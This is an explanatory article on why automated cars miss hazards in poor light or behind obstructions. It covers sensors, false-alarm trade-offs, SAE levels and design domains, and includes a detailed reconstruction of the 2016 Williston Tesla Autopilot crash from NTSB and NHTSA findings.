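# How Automated Cars Fail to See in Poor Light and Behind Obstructions, and What the 2016 Tesla Truck Collision Shows

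## How an automated car sees, and the conditions it is designed for

An automated car uses software to do some or all of the driving, such as steering, keeping its speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead, and braking when something is in the way. The software builds a picture of the road from sensor data, and that picture can be wrong. Darkness can hide a pedestrian from a camera, and a parked van can hide a child from every sensor on the car. A system can also have a vehicle in full view and still not brake, because its designers never built it to recognise a vehicle from that side. The best-known case is the collision of 7 May 2016 near Williston, Florida, in which a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, the company's system for adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, drove under a truck that was crossing the highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Whether rare conditions or limits that engineers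 already knew about caused crashes like this one depends on how these cars detect things and on the conditions their makers design them for.

### From sensor to brake

In an automated car, sensors survey the surroundings, computers turn the sensor data into instructions, and motors follow those instructions to operate the steering, accelerator and brakes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes this basic layout in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017).

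Automated cars rely mainly on cameras, radar and lidar. A camera records colour and fine detail, which lets software read signs, lane markings and brake lights. It depends on light from the scene, and a single image gives no direct measure of distance. Radar sends out radio waves and uses the echoes to measure an object's distance and how fast it is approaching. It keeps working in darkness, rain and fog (Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues, *All You Need for Object Detection*, 2025), but it gives only a coarse idea of shape. Lidar times the reflections of its own laser pulses to build a precise three-dimensional map of the surroundings. It needs no outside light, but it adds a good deal to the price of a car. Most designs combine data from several sensors to judge what is on the road, which engineers call sensor fusion.

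Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) is 100 metres behind a van travelling at 10 metres per second. The car has five seconds before it hits the van. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical sequence for handling such a situation. In sensing, the van fills a small patch of the camera image and returns a radar echo. In detection, the software marks that patch as an object separate from the road and the sky. Classification gives the object a label, such as van, cyclist or overhead sign, usually with a score for how well the label fits. Tracking links the detections from one frame to the next, which lets the software work out that there is one van, in the car's own lane, moving at 10 metres per second. Prediction extends that motion a few seconds ahead. The planning software then compares the van's expected path with the car's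 own and decides whether to brake.

If braking slows the car by 6 metres per second every second, the car needs 33 metres to slow to the van's speed. It must finish every step before braking while the gap shrinks from 100 metres to 33, which takes about 3.3 seconds. If poor light delays detection until the van is 50 metres away, only 0.8 seconds remain before it must brake.

An early mistake also affects the later stages. Each stage usually passes on a short description of the object, such as its position and speed, and discards the rest. If detection misses the van, tracking and prediction receive no data about it. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), a paper on combining camera and lidar data, notes that designers of staged systems have not yet found a practical way to stop errors from building up like this.

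Many newer systems no longer run these steps as separate programs. With version 12 of its "Full Self-Driving" software (FSD), released in 2024, Tesla put a single neural network between the camera images and the controls, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. Engineers call such designs end-to-end. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that they can still have internal structure, since designers may keep recognisable parts and train them together towards good driving. But it is harder to tell afterwards which step went wrong. The 2016 Tesla ran the steps separately, so its failure is easier to analyse.

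### Missed detections and false alarms

A missed detection is a failure to register something that is there. A false alarm is a reaction to something absent or harmless, which drivers call phantom braking. A car brakes only when its evidence of a hazard passes some threshold. If engineers lower the threshold, the car detects more real hazards but also brakes for more shadows and overhead signs, while raising it gives a smoother ride but more missed hazards.

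False alarms are hard to keep rare because nearly all driving is uneventful. A system that judges the road ahead ten times a second makes 36,000 judgements an hour. If it wrongly decides to brake once in a million judgements, the driver gets a needless stop about every 28 hours of driving.

A car can reduce false alarms by braking only when two sensors both detect a hazard, but it will then miss more real hazards. Suppose, for illustration, that a camera and a radar each miss 5% of real hazards and each raise a false alarm in 1% of harmless scenes, and that their errors are independent. A car that brakes only when both detect a hazard has false alarms in 0.01% of harmless scenes but misses almost 10% of hazards. If it brakes when either sensor detects one, it misses only 0.25% of hazards but has false alarms in almost 2% of harmless scenes. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration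 (NHTSA, 2017) found in its inquiry into the 2016 crash that the Tesla's automatic emergency braking (AEB) required agreement between camera and radar before it would act. NHTSA also reported that the camera system relied on a large set of images of the rear ends of vehicles, and that its designers had tuned the software to avoid unnecessary braking.

Engineers had faced this choice years earlier over crossing-path collisions, in which another vehicle moves across the car's path. A carmakers' research partnership sponsored by NHTSA tested such scenarios on tracks and reported in 2011 that the braking systems usually recognised the crossing vehicle very late or not at all. The engineers thought braking for crossing vehicles was unlikely to reach the market soon, partly because it might cause more unwanted activations. When NHTSA surveyed a dozen manufacturers after the Williston crash, none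 reported an AEB system, up to and including the 2016 model year, designed to brake for crossing traffic.

There is a case for accepting missed hazards when an attentive driver sits behind the wheel. The driver can still brake for a hazard the system misses, but can do little when the car brakes hard by itself with a truck close behind. There is little recorded harm from phantom braking, however. In June 2026, NHTSA (2026) closed a four-year inquiry into 695,000 Teslas with about 25,900 reported incidents of unexpected braking and no recorded crashes. The regulator cited a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). At the rate these cars produced them, false alarms therefore seem more a nuisance than a danger.

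US rules now limit both errors. The eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, which applies to most new cars from September 2029, requires a car to stop short of a vehicle or a pedestrian dummy in track tests. The car must also not brake sharply in false-alarm tests, which use a steel plate like those that cover holes in roadworks. Carmakers objected that the stricter braking tests would cause more false alarms, as Automotive News reported in *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking automakers say* (2024).

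### Poor light and blocked views

"Poor visibility" covers several problems with different causes, three of which involve light: darkness, low contrast and glare. In darkness, too little light reaches the camera. In low contrast, there may be plenty of light, but the object and its background are so similar in brightness or colour that the software finds no edge between them, such as a pale vehicle against a pale sky or a dark coat against a dark hedge. Glare occurs when too much light from one direction, usually from a low sun or oncoming headlights, washes out part of the image. The car's own headlights help in darkness but do little about low contrast or glare.

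The other problems come from occlusion, which occurs when an object hides all or part of a road user. A witness at Williston, who was driving some way behind the truck, told the NTSB that he had watched the Tesla for several seconds before the trailer blocked his view of it. Similarly, a car's sensors can be in perfect order and still get no signal from a child behind a van.

Sensor blockage occurs when dirt, water or ice covers a lens or radar housing on the car. Strong glare can blind a camera just as completely, even when nothing covers the lens. The distinction between occlusion and sensor blockage matters because a car may be able to detect that its own sensor has stopped working, using software that engineers call degradation detection. A child hidden behind a van causes no sensor fault, so the car can at most infer that the van might be hiding someone.

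### Who must watch the road

SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The easiest way to understand the levels is to ask who has to watch the road at each one.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who steps in when the system cannot cope |
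|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System | System | A person who must respond when the system asks |
| 4 | System | System | System |
| 5 | System, wherever a person could drive | System | System |

AEB has no place on this scale above Level 0, because it acts for a moment and then hands everything back.

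The Tesla that crashed in 2016 was a Level 2 car, meaning it had driver assistance but was not self-driving, and its driver had to watch the road for the whole trip. Under SAE International's definition, a Level 2 system cannot recognise or respond to some events, so the driver has to supervise it. If the system misses a truck, the driver is still expected to see it. Driverless taxis are Level 4 and have no human driver as a backup.

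The levels describe who is responsible for what, and they are a poor guide to how capable a system is. Nebot and Berrio Perez write that Tesla's current FSD (Supervised) can handle almost an entire city journey but remains at Level 2 because the driver must be ready to take over at any instant. The level doesn't change if the driver stops watching, since that person is still the driver under SAE International's definitions.

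### The operational design domain

No system below Level 5 works everywhere. The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to work: the type of road, the weather, the light, the speed and so on. The manufacturer decides what goes into it. One of SAE International's own examples fits in a sentence: a vehicle that operates only within a particular military base, only in daylight, and at no more than 25 mph. A fuller specification, invented here for a motorway system, might read:

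- Road: divided highway with entry and exit by ramps only, no crossroads
- Lane markings: visible on both sides of the lane
- Speed: up to 120 km/h
- Light: at least 2,000 lux on the road surface, and no driving towards a sun less than 15 degrees above the horizon
- Weather: no rain, snow or fog

The eCFR braking standard requires daylight tests to be run at 2,000 lux or more (lux measures the light that falls on a surface), with no low sun within 25 degrees of the car's heading. These are test-track conditions, not an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of conditions an automated system is designed for, but they show that "good light" can be defined in numbers.

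Some of these limits are much easier for a car to check than others. It can identify the type of road from a map and its satellite position, and calculate the angle of the sun from the time, its position and its compass heading. Fog is harder to check because the car may have to judge it with the same cameras that the fog impairs. A limit can also depend on how long a condition lasts. SAE International describes a Level 3 system that keeps driving through a short stretch of faded lane lines and asks the human to take over only if the stretch goes on too long.

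Designers build Level 3 and Level 4 systems to monitor whether they are within their operational design domain (ODD) and not to operate outside it. Under SAE International's scheme, Level 1 and Level 2 systems are not expected to do this, and the driver decides whether conditions are suitable. For cars with these systems, the ODD may appear only as a warning in the owner's manual.

### Three ways to fall outside the model

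Every driving system contains a model of the road, which comes from rules that engineers wrote, data they trained the system on, or both. An unmodelled condition is a situation that this model does not represent. People often say of such cases that "the system had never seen anything like it", a description that covers cases arising in at least three different ways.

Sometimes an automated car encounters a condition that nobody foresaw. Nebot and Berrio Perez call the range of possible road scenes effectively unbounded, so engineers cannot write a rule for each one, and even a vast collection of driving data will lack some of them. But rare events can be foreseen. Haeri Boroujeni and colleagues observe that public data sets contain few near-collisions and few pedestrians crossing in low light. Engineers still know that people cross roads at night. A condition also stops being unforeseen once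 it has caused a crash or appeared in a test report. Anyone who calls a condition unforeseen therefore needs to show what the designers knew and when.

In other cases designers foresaw the condition and left it out because handling it would have cost too much, worked too poorly, or set off too many false alarms. Crossing traffic before 2016 was one such condition, as the 2011 track tests show. The designers would have learned nothing new from more driving data. The useful questions are whether leaving the condition out was reasonable and whether the people in the car understood that the system did not handle it.

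Finally, the manual may exclude a condition that the car cannot detect. A warning against using the system in dense fog or blinding sun does little good if the software still treats a washed-out image as an empty road. This concern underlies NHTSA's inquiries into FSD, which relies on cameras alone. Tesla developed degradation detection for FSD as the company moved away from radar, a change that began in mid-2021 according to NHTSA (2026). NHTSA (2026) describes the alleged defect as a failure "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver" in reduced visibility.

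A car may also be able to detect that it has left its operational design domain and keep driving anyway. In 2016, Autopilot had map data on the type of road it was on, but Tesla still let drivers switch it on where traffic could cross. The fault was that Tesla did not enforce the limits of the domain, which a better model of the road would not have fixed.

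## The Williston collision: what the investigators found

The Tesla's driver was a 40-year-old man who travelled often for work. On 7 May 2016 he finished a job in Cedar Key, Florida, and set off for another in North Carolina. The NTSB reconstructed his drive mainly from a memory card in the car, which logged speed, steering, braking and the state of Autopilot. He left at 3:55 p.m. and crashed 41 minutes later. Autopilot was on for 37 of those minutes.

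### The drive and the collision

Autopilot gauged the driver's attention by measuring small turning forces on the steering wheel, and the weight of a resting hand was enough to register. During the trip the car detected his hands seven times, for 25 seconds in all. NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* (2018), a separate reconstruction that drew on the same log, gives ten detections and 26 seconds, a difference too small to matter. The car displayed seven messages telling him to hold the wheel, and six times he did not respond before a chime sounded. He always responded before the second, louder chime.

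Autopilot was on for nearly three and a half hours across three drives that day, and the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for less than three minutes of that time. Tesla had sent the automatic steering software to the car in October 2015. According to NHTSA, the car had since covered about 32,600 miles, 81% of them on Autopilot.

A little over six minutes before the crash, soon after turning onto US Highway 27A in Bronson, he switched Autopilot on for the third time. Outside the town the road becomes a divided highway with two lanes each way, but side roads and driveways still join it directly. According to Tesla's manual, the automatic steering was for roads with entry and exit ramps. He set the cruise speed to 65 mph, the speed limit, and then raised it in three steps. The third, to 74 mph (119 km/h), came 1 minute 51 seconds before impact and was his last recorded action.

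In those final six minutes the car detected his hands on the wheel for three seconds and gave no warning. At that speed the software waited between one and five minutes before its first warning. It also counted use of the cruise control lever as a sign of attention, so his speed changes may have delayed the warning.

A truck with a 53-foot refrigerated trailer was approaching from the opposite direction. Its driver moved into the left-turn lane and turned across the eastbound lanes towards a side road. The Tesla hit the right side of the trailer at 74 mph and passed underneath. The impact sheared off the Tesla's roof and killed its driver. The car ran on for about 910 feet, through two wire fences and into a utility pole. Its airbags did not inflate until it hit the pole, more than eight seconds after the first impact, most likely because passing under the trailer had slowed it very little.

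The car's log shows that in the last ten seconds before the collision, its speed stayed between 73.9 and 74.1 mph, the steering wheel stayed within a degree of straight ahead, and nobody touched the brake. The NTSB found no record that the car had identified the truck, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object. Forward collision warning, which alerts the driver to a likely crash, and automatic emergency braking (AEB) were switched on, but neither activated.

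The driver did not react. The NTSB concluded that he was not paying attention to the road but could not determine why. NHTSA's investigators found a laptop in the car and a compatible mount on the passenger side, but they could not establish whether he was using the laptop. His phone records contain no calls or texts near the time of the crash.

### How much time there was

The road is straight at this point, but eastbound traffic comes over a low crest west of the intersection. The NTSB calculated from highway plans that the two drivers could see each other from 1,132 feet (345 metres). A car at 74 mph covers 108.5 feet per second, so each driver had up to 10.4 seconds (1,132 ÷ 108.5) to notice the other and act.

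For comparison, a car's stopping distance is the distance it covers while the driver reacts plus the distance it covers while braking. For speed *v*, reaction time *t* and deceleration *a*, this is *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*). *Engineering and Technical Concepts*, a guide from the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), gives values for *t* and *a*. Road designers assume a slow reaction and gentle braking, so that a road suits nearly everyone. The average driver reacts faster and brakes harder, and most cars can brake harder still in an emergency, at 0.7 g (22.5 feet per second squared) or more.

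| Assumption | Reaction time | Deceleration | Stopping distance from 74 mph | Time to spare out of 10.4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road designers' driver | 2.5 s | 11.2 ft/s² | 797 ft | 3.1 s |
| Average driver | 1.1 s | 17.7 ft/s² | 452 ft | 6.3 s |
| Average reaction, emergency braking | 1.1 s | 22.5 ft/s² | 381 ft | 6.9 s |

These figures are for a level road. The Tesla was going down a slope of roughly 2%, which adds about 35 feet to the first figure. *Sight Distance*, from the Texas highway department's (TxDOT) design manual, uses the same reaction time and deceleration and gives 815.5 feet for 75 mph on a level road, so the calculation is consistent with ordinary engineering practice.

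The time to spare is somewhat overstated, because the truck was not crossing for the whole 10.4 seconds, and a truck waiting in the median is no reason for an emergency stop. No data survived from the truck, so NHTSA's investigators estimated its movements. They accepted the truck driver's account that he had stopped in the median, and assumed that he then pulled away at 0.11 g, a typical rate for a loaded truck. At that rate, the truck would have taken 6.8 seconds to travel about 82 feet to the point of impact, or 6.3 to 7.3 seconds if the distance was 15% shorter or longer.

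The shortest of those times began when the truck started to move, with the Tesla 684 feet away. An average driver who started to react only then would have stopped with more than 200 feet to spare. The driver assumed in road design would not have stopped in time, but might not have needed to. The Tesla struck the trailer about 25 feet from its rear end, when the truck was moving at roughly 16 mph, so the trailer would have cleared the car's path a little over a second later. Even slow and gentle braking would have delayed the car by about 1.4 seconds, just long enough for the trailer to clear its path.

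The Tesla's driver would have had less time to react if the truck never stopped. NHTSA's investigators calculated that a truck rolling through the turn at 10 to 15 mph would have needed only 3.2 to 4.9 seconds. An average driver who waited for the truck to start crossing could still have stopped in 4.9 seconds, but in 3.2 seconds could only have slowed before the impact. The witness who was following the truck could not tell whether it had stopped or was moving very slowly, but he thought the Tesla would have to slow down.

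NHTSA's estimate of how long the driver could have seen the truck is lower than the NTSB's. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the report that closed the agency's defect inquiry, states that the truck should have been visible to the Tesla's driver for at least seven seconds. For the visibility study used in the later reconstruction, investigators returned to the site in December 2016 with a sedan and a truck of suitable height. *Special Crash Investigations Program* (Herrera, 2018), a presentation by a member of NHTSA's crash investigation division, reports that the person in the sedan began to see the top of the truck from 1,417 feet and could see all of it from 961 feet. The investigators counted only from the point where the driver could see the whole truck and the whole intersection, at least 787 feet before the impact. At the Tesla's speed, that distance takes 7.25 seconds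 to cover. The two agencies therefore agree about the road and the speed, but differ over how much of the truck a driver has to see before they start counting.

An automatic system avoids the delay of moving a foot to the brake pedal, but it may start responding later than a driver would. Braking to a stop from 74 mph at 0.7 g takes 261 feet, a distance the Tesla covered in 2.4 seconds without braking. It hit the truck about 45 feet behind the front. On NHTSA's estimate of the truck's acceleration, the front would have entered the Tesla's path only about 2.5 seconds before the collision. A system that reacted only to obstacles already in its path would have had almost no time to recognise the truck and still stop. To brake earlier, it would have had to predict from the truck's movement across the median that it was about to block the lane, as an attentive driver does without effort.

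### How the car decided to brake

The 2015 Model S had one forward-facing camera and one forward-facing radar. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) needed the two to agree, whether or not Autopilot was on. Mobileye's EyeQ3 chip used the camera's images to identify vehicles. It relied on rear views, and NHTSA notes that complex or unusual shapes could delay or prevent identification. The radar was meant to detect vehicles moving along the same line as the Tesla, such as a slower car ahead.

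This arrangement suits rear-end collisions, because the car ahead shows its rear to the camera and moves in the same direction, so both sensors can recognize it. At Williston, the camera faced the side of a trailer, which did not count as a true target in the chip's data, and the trailer was moving across the Tesla's path. Both halves of the test were therefore likely to fail, and either failure was enough to prevent braking.

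The car had a second way to trigger braking, and the investigations explain its failure less well. With cruise control on, the NTSB reports, the car could also brake for an object in its path that the camera had detected but could not classify as a vehicle, provided that the radar detected it too. A trailer across the lane would seem to qualify, but the log shows no detection by this route either. Training on rear views explains why the software did not label the trailer as a vehicle, but not why the car failed to treat it as an unidentified obstacle. Neither agency established whether the camera, the radar or both had missed it. Pictures from the moment might have settled this, but the only images on the memory card came from an earlier, unrelated event.

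Even detecting the truck might not have prevented the crash. According to the NTSB, the car's AEB applied the brakes once it had determined that a frontal collision was unavoidable. Its main purpose was to make collisions less severe, though it could prevent some. Cruise control could brake earlier, at up to 0.5 g, but only for a vehicle it had detected.

Shortly after the crash, NHTSA ran track tests on a 2015 Tesla Model S and, for comparison, a 2015 Mercedes C300. The testers first tried rear-end situations, in which the vehicle ahead was stopped, moving more slowly or braking. They ran each test with a person driving, with adaptive cruise control on, and with cruise control and lane centring on together. Both cars avoided a collision in most of these tests, and cruise control usually braked hard enough without help from the emergency system. The testers then used a realistic dummy vehicle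 that either drove straight across the test car's path or turned left across it. Neither car responded effectively in either situation.

The Mercedes result suggests that the problem was not unique to Tesla. It fits the 2011 track research and the manufacturers' answers to NHTSA's survey. Some owners' manuals warned drivers about crossing traffic. BMW's, which NHTSA cites, stated that the car's adaptive cruise control does not slow for cross traffic. Tesla's manual listed a few situations in which the car might miss a vehicle and warned that the list was incomplete.

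The tests are limited evidence about the Williston collision. They covered two models, and NHTSA's account does not give the speeds or the number of crossing runs. It also mentions no test with a high trailer, which has open space beneath it.

### Two agencies, two conclusions

NHTSA regulates vehicle safety and can act against a manufacturer whose cars have a safety defect. Its inquiry, PE16-007, opened on 28 June 2016, covered 43,781 Tesla cars and closed on 19 January 2017. The NTSB has no power to regulate, and by law it does not assign blame. It adopted its report on 12 September 2017.

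| | NHTSA, January 2017 | NTSB, September 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Do these cars have a safety defect? | What caused this crash? |
| Automatic braking | Worked as designed; crossing traffic was beyond its expected abilities | Did not identify the truck, and Tesla had not designed it to |
| Tesla's driver | Appears to have been distracted for at least seven seconds | Inattentive because he relied too much on the automation |
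| Monitoring of the driver | Tesla appears to have dealt with the unreasonable risk from misuse | Did not effectively keep the driver engaged |
| Conclusion | No defect identified | Truck driver failed to yield and car driver was inattentive; Autopilot's operational design contributed |

The agencies agree about the braking system. A system can work as its designers intended and still contribute to a crash if the design leaves something out and the person in the car does not allow for it. NHTSA also limited its conclusion, writing in its closing report that ending the inquiry "does not constitute a finding by NHTSA that no safety-related defect exists".

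The investigators disagreed about the driver. US law can treat a risk from misuse as a defect if the misuse is reasonably foreseeable, so NHTSA had to consider whether Tesla should have expected a driver to look away for so long. It cited a General Motors study of drivers using similar systems, in which most glances away from the road lasted three seconds or less. NHTSA called a distraction of more than seven seconds "uncommon, but foreseeable". It then ordered Tesla to explain which kinds of misuse it had considered. Tesla's engineers had considered drivers who stopped paying attention, fell asleep or used Autopilot in unsuitable places, and had tested safeguards against them. NHTSA accepted that these safeguards appeared to address the unreasonable risk.

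The NTSB judged the safeguards' performance on this trip inadequate. It argued that driving depends on sight, and that a hand on the wheel is a poor indication of where the driver is looking. The log supports that judgement and shows that the system did not even keep the driver's hands on the wheel. After repeated warnings earlier in the trip, it still let the driver go almost six minutes without touching the wheel.

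In NHTSA's favour, Tesla had already changed the software. According to the NTSB, version 8, released in September 2016, disabled Autopilot after three warnings in one trip. The Williston driver had set off three chimes in his first 21 minutes on Autopilot. If he had behaved the same way under the new rule, he would have lost the system well before he reached the highway where he died. But he might instead have learned to touch the wheel more often without watching the road any more closely, which is the weakness the NTSB identified. The update was an improvement, but the evidence from this trip supports the NTSB over NHTSA on the system in use at the time.

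The agencies also treated the name "Autopilot" differently. NHTSA acknowledged that other authorities had raised concerns about it but left the matter outside its inquiry. Christopher Hart, a member of the NTSB's board, addressed it in a separate statement that the chairman joined. Hart wrote that airline pilots know they still have a crucial role when the autopilot is on, but the public might conclude from the name that they don't need to pay attention. He thought Tesla had introduced the automation without thinking enough about the people who would use it.

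According to NHTSA's report, crashes that set off the airbags fell by almost 40% per mile after Tesla installed the automatic steering software. This supports Tesla less strongly than it seems to, because the figure covers all miles driven before and after installation, including those driven with Autopilot off. It therefore cannot show whether a car is safer while Autopilot is steering, and it is not directly relevant to crossing traffic.

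### What one investigation can establish

Investigations like this are good at establishing what happened. Another motorist told police that the Tesla had overtaken her about a mile before the crash, while she was driving at 85 mph. The car's log recorded a steady 74 mph for nearly two minutes, and NHTSA's investigators rejected her account. They also found no trace of the portable DVD player that journalists had reported was in the car.

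Much of this evidence depended on Tesla. Only Tesla had the software to read the log, and its representative had removed the memory card before NHTSA's crash team heard of the collision. Nothing suggests that the company altered the data, but the NTSB concluded that nobody could analyse or verify such records without the manufacturer's involvement. The evidence about the truck is weaker still. Its engine computer lost the crash data because someone moved the truck the next day. The truck driver refused to speak to the NTSB. He first told NHTSA's investigators that he had not seen the Tesla, but later said that he had seen it come over the crest and thought he had time to finish the turn. The estimate of 6.3 to 7.3 seconds is based partly on that second account.

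The crash alone shows only that the system missed one truck. The evidence that cars of this generation could not be relied on to brake for crossing vehicles comes from the track tests and from what manufacturers said about their own designs. To work out how often Autopilot missed crossing traffic, investigators would have needed to know how many vehicles had crossed in front of Teslas on Autopilot, and how often the driver had braked because the car did not. When a driver avoids a truck in time, there is usually no public record of it.

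It is also hard to separate the causes of a single crash when they were all present together. Tesla pointed to a white trailer against a bright sky. The trailer was also side-on, high off the ground and moving across the road, and the log does not show which of these kept the car from detecting it. The track tests give some evidence about the crossing movement, because both cars failed to respond to crossing vehicles there too. Measuring the effect of colour and light would have required a test with the same car and trailer under a different sky.

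## Tesla's explanation compared with the record

Tesla published its account of the crash in a blog post, "A Tragic Loss", on 30 June 2016, nearly eight weeks after the collision and one day after the company learned of NHTSA's inquiry. Neither agency published its findings until months later. WRAL TechWire, a technology news site, reproduced the post in full. Many later descriptions of the crash draw on two sentences from the post, one of which people have often misread.

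### What Tesla wrote

Tesla wrote that neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the trailer's white side "against a brightly lit sky", and that the car therefore did not brake. Strictly, Tesla gave only one cause here, the failure to notice the trailer. The white side and the bright sky are part of the description, but most readers take them as the reason for that failure. The wording also suggests that the car and the driver missed the trailer for the same reason. Tesla could not have known what the driver saw. The NTSB later concluded that he was not paying attention, so he may have missed the trailer whatever its colour.

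Tesla wrote in the post that the car passed under the trailer because of the trailer's high ride height, its position across the road and "the extremely rare circumstances of the impact". "Rare" here describes the way the car struck the trailer. Tesla made no claim in that sentence about how rarely Autopilot would miss a crossing truck. Tesla added that the car's safety features would probably have prevented serious injury if the car had hit the front or rear of the trailer.

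Within weeks, other writers had applied Tesla's phrase about the impact to Autopilot's failure to see the truck. Foley & Lardner, a US law firm, wrote on its blog that the trailer's height, white side and position presented "extremely rare circumstances" that made it hard for Autopilot to distinguish the trailer from the sky. The change matters because it implies that Autopilot would nearly always see the next truck, although the rarity of the impact is no evidence of how well the system detects trucks.

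Tesla partly invited this reading by predicting, near the end of the post, that injuries would become less likely as its software "accounts for increasingly rare events". This implies that the crash was a rare event.

It is not rare for a vehicle to cross the road ahead, although a car passing right under a trailer at full speed may well be. According to the NTSB, intersection crashes account for 36% of all crashes. The agency also cites Toma and colleagues (2014), who analyzed 17 situations that lead to crashes involving heavy trucks. Straight crossing paths at junctions without traffic lights ranked second by cost, at $3.8 billion a year.

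### The bright sky and the white trailer

The weather was clear at the time of the collision, 4:36 p.m., and the NTSB placed the sun high in the sky and behind the Tesla. A calculation from the date, time and coordinates puts the sun about 45 degrees above the horizon and almost due west, so it could not have shone into the Tesla's camera, which faced roughly east. The witness behind the truck told investigators that glare was not a problem. He was driving west, towards the sun, so glare was more likely to affect him than the Tesla.

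This evidence makes glare a very unlikely cause, but Tesla had not blamed glare. Its wording better fits low contrast between the trailer and the sky, which the sun's position does not rule out. The sun was shining on the side of the trailer that faced the camera. White paint in full sun can be nearly as bright as the sky behind it or stand out clearly against deep blue, depending on the paint, the haze and the camera's exposure, none of which anyone recorded.

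Pictures from the Tesla's camera could have confirmed or ruled out the low-contrast explanation, but investigators recovered none of the crash. If Tesla had any when it wrote its post, neither agency reported them. The explanation is therefore untested rather than contradicted by the evidence.

Even if Tesla's explanation is right, it accounts only for the camera missing the trailer's white side, and the camera still had other parts of the truck to detect. The white side began about a metre above the road. Below it were wheels and a shaded underside, much of which had road rather than sky behind it. The tractor also crossed the Tesla's lane before the trailer did. The Tesla hit the truck about 45 feet behind the truck's front, so some part of the truck had already been in the car's path for roughly two seconds.

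Tesla's explanation has gained authority since 2016 through being repeated. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a comparative legal study, says NHTSA found that Autopilot missed the trailer because of its light colour against a bright sky. In its closing report, NHTSA instead pointed to the design limits of the camera software and the radar. It noted that the day was clear and the road dry, but did not mention the sky or the trailer's colour.

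### The height of the trailer

The trailer's height explains the driver's injuries well. The rear edge of the Tesla's hood was about three feet above the ground, and the NTSB found that the headrests were at least 3.5 inches higher than the trailer's bottom edge. The front of the car, which is built to absorb a collision, went under the trailer, so the roof and its pillars took the impact at the height of the driver's head. A lamp hanging below the side of the trailer scraped the hood as the car passed underneath.

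US rules did not require trailers to have side guards to stop cars from going under them. The NTSB doubted that guards would have changed the outcome of this crash much. Tests of such guards typically use cars traveling at 35 mph, and a car at 74 mph has about four and a half times as much energy.

Height is much less useful for explaining why the car did not detect the trailer. Morris (2016), in *Fatal Tesla Crash Suggests Autopilot 'Blind Spot'*, reported a theory from Jason Torchinsky, a writer at the car site Jalopnik, that the radar in the car's nose might miss objects above the level of the hood. Some evidence supported this theory. In Utah, a Model S moving by itself at low speed under the Summon feature had run into the overhanging tail of a trailer, and Tesla had warned in its own literature that the car might not detect objects hanging from a ceiling.

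But the geometry makes this explanation more plausible in a car park than on a highway. Suppose the radar is half a metre above the road and the bottom of the trailer is one metre above it. From two metres away, the trailer's lower edge is 14 degrees above the radar's horizontal. From 80 metres, roughly the distance the Tesla needed for an emergency stop, the angle is less than 0.4 degrees. A radar that could not cover such a small angle would be of little use for following ordinary traffic.

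*Savvy* (2024), a paper on the design of automated vehicles, lists "high ride height" among the reasons Tesla gave for the camera's failure. In the blog post, Tesla used those words only to explain why the car went under the trailer, but it connected height with detection soon afterwards in an argument with its camera supplier.

### Musk, Mobileye and the overhead sign

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that the radar "tunes out what looks like an overhead road sign to avoid false braking events", according to a news report archived by the AI Incident Database. A sign above a highway is a large, stationary metal object directly ahead of the car. Radar gives only a coarse idea of shape, so it may not show whether such an object hangs over the road or blocks it. A car that braked for every such echo would often brake needlessly for signs and bridges.

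A crossing trailer can produce a radar echo similar to a fixed sign's because it moves across the road and hardly at all along it. At Williston, the radar would have measured the trailer approaching at about 74 mph, the Tesla's own speed.

Mobileye, the Israeli company whose chip processed the camera's images, gave a different explanation. In a statement published by BGR, a technology news site, Mobileye's chief communications officer, Dan Galves, said that automatic emergency braking systems at the time were specifically for rear-end collisions and were "not designed to actuate upon" a vehicle crossing from the side. Mobileye planned for its systems to detect vehicles turning across a car's path from 2018.

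Tesla quickly disputed this in a reply published by the electric-vehicle site Electrek. The company said that since January 2016 Autopilot had braked for "any interruption of the ground plane" in the car's path if the radar gave a matching signal. The ground plane is the road surface as it appears to the camera. By this account, the camera only had to detect that something was blocking its view of the road, even if it could not recognise the object as a truck. Tesla blamed the truck's "high, white side", combined with a radar signal that would have looked much like one from an overhead sign. The height could matter because a camera can still see some of the road beneath a raised trailer.

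Neither company was neutral, since Tesla was under federal investigation and Mobileye had its own product to defend. In September, Mobileye's chairman, Amnon Shashua, said his company had broken with Tesla because Tesla was "pushing the envelope in terms of safety", Fortune (2016) reported.

Tesla was also less certain in private than these statements suggest. Senator John Thune had written to Musk, quoting the "brightly lit sky" sentence and asking whether the technology had performed as intended, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Thune Seeks Answers from Elon Musk on Autopilot Technology*. Tesla briefed the committee's staff on 28 July. Reuters' *Tesla Is Mulling Over a Pair of Theories to Explain Autopilot Crash* (2016) cites a person familiar with the meeting, who said the company was still trying to understand the failure. Its two theories were that the camera and radar had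 both missed the trailer, or that the radar had detected it and the software had discounted the signal. The Associated Press' *Tesla looking at cameras, radar in Florida crash* (2016), also citing an unnamed source, reports that the cameras missed the truck in both theories. Musk had given the second theory as the explanation four weeks earlier, but his engineers still regarded it as one of two possibilities.

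### How well Tesla's account holds up

Tesla's account has more merit than critics might expect. With cruise control on, the car could brake not only for the rear ends of vehicles ahead but also for an unclassified object that both sensors detected, so the colour of the sky could have mattered. NHTSA noted that the system was also meant to avoid pedestrians and stationary objects in the car's path.

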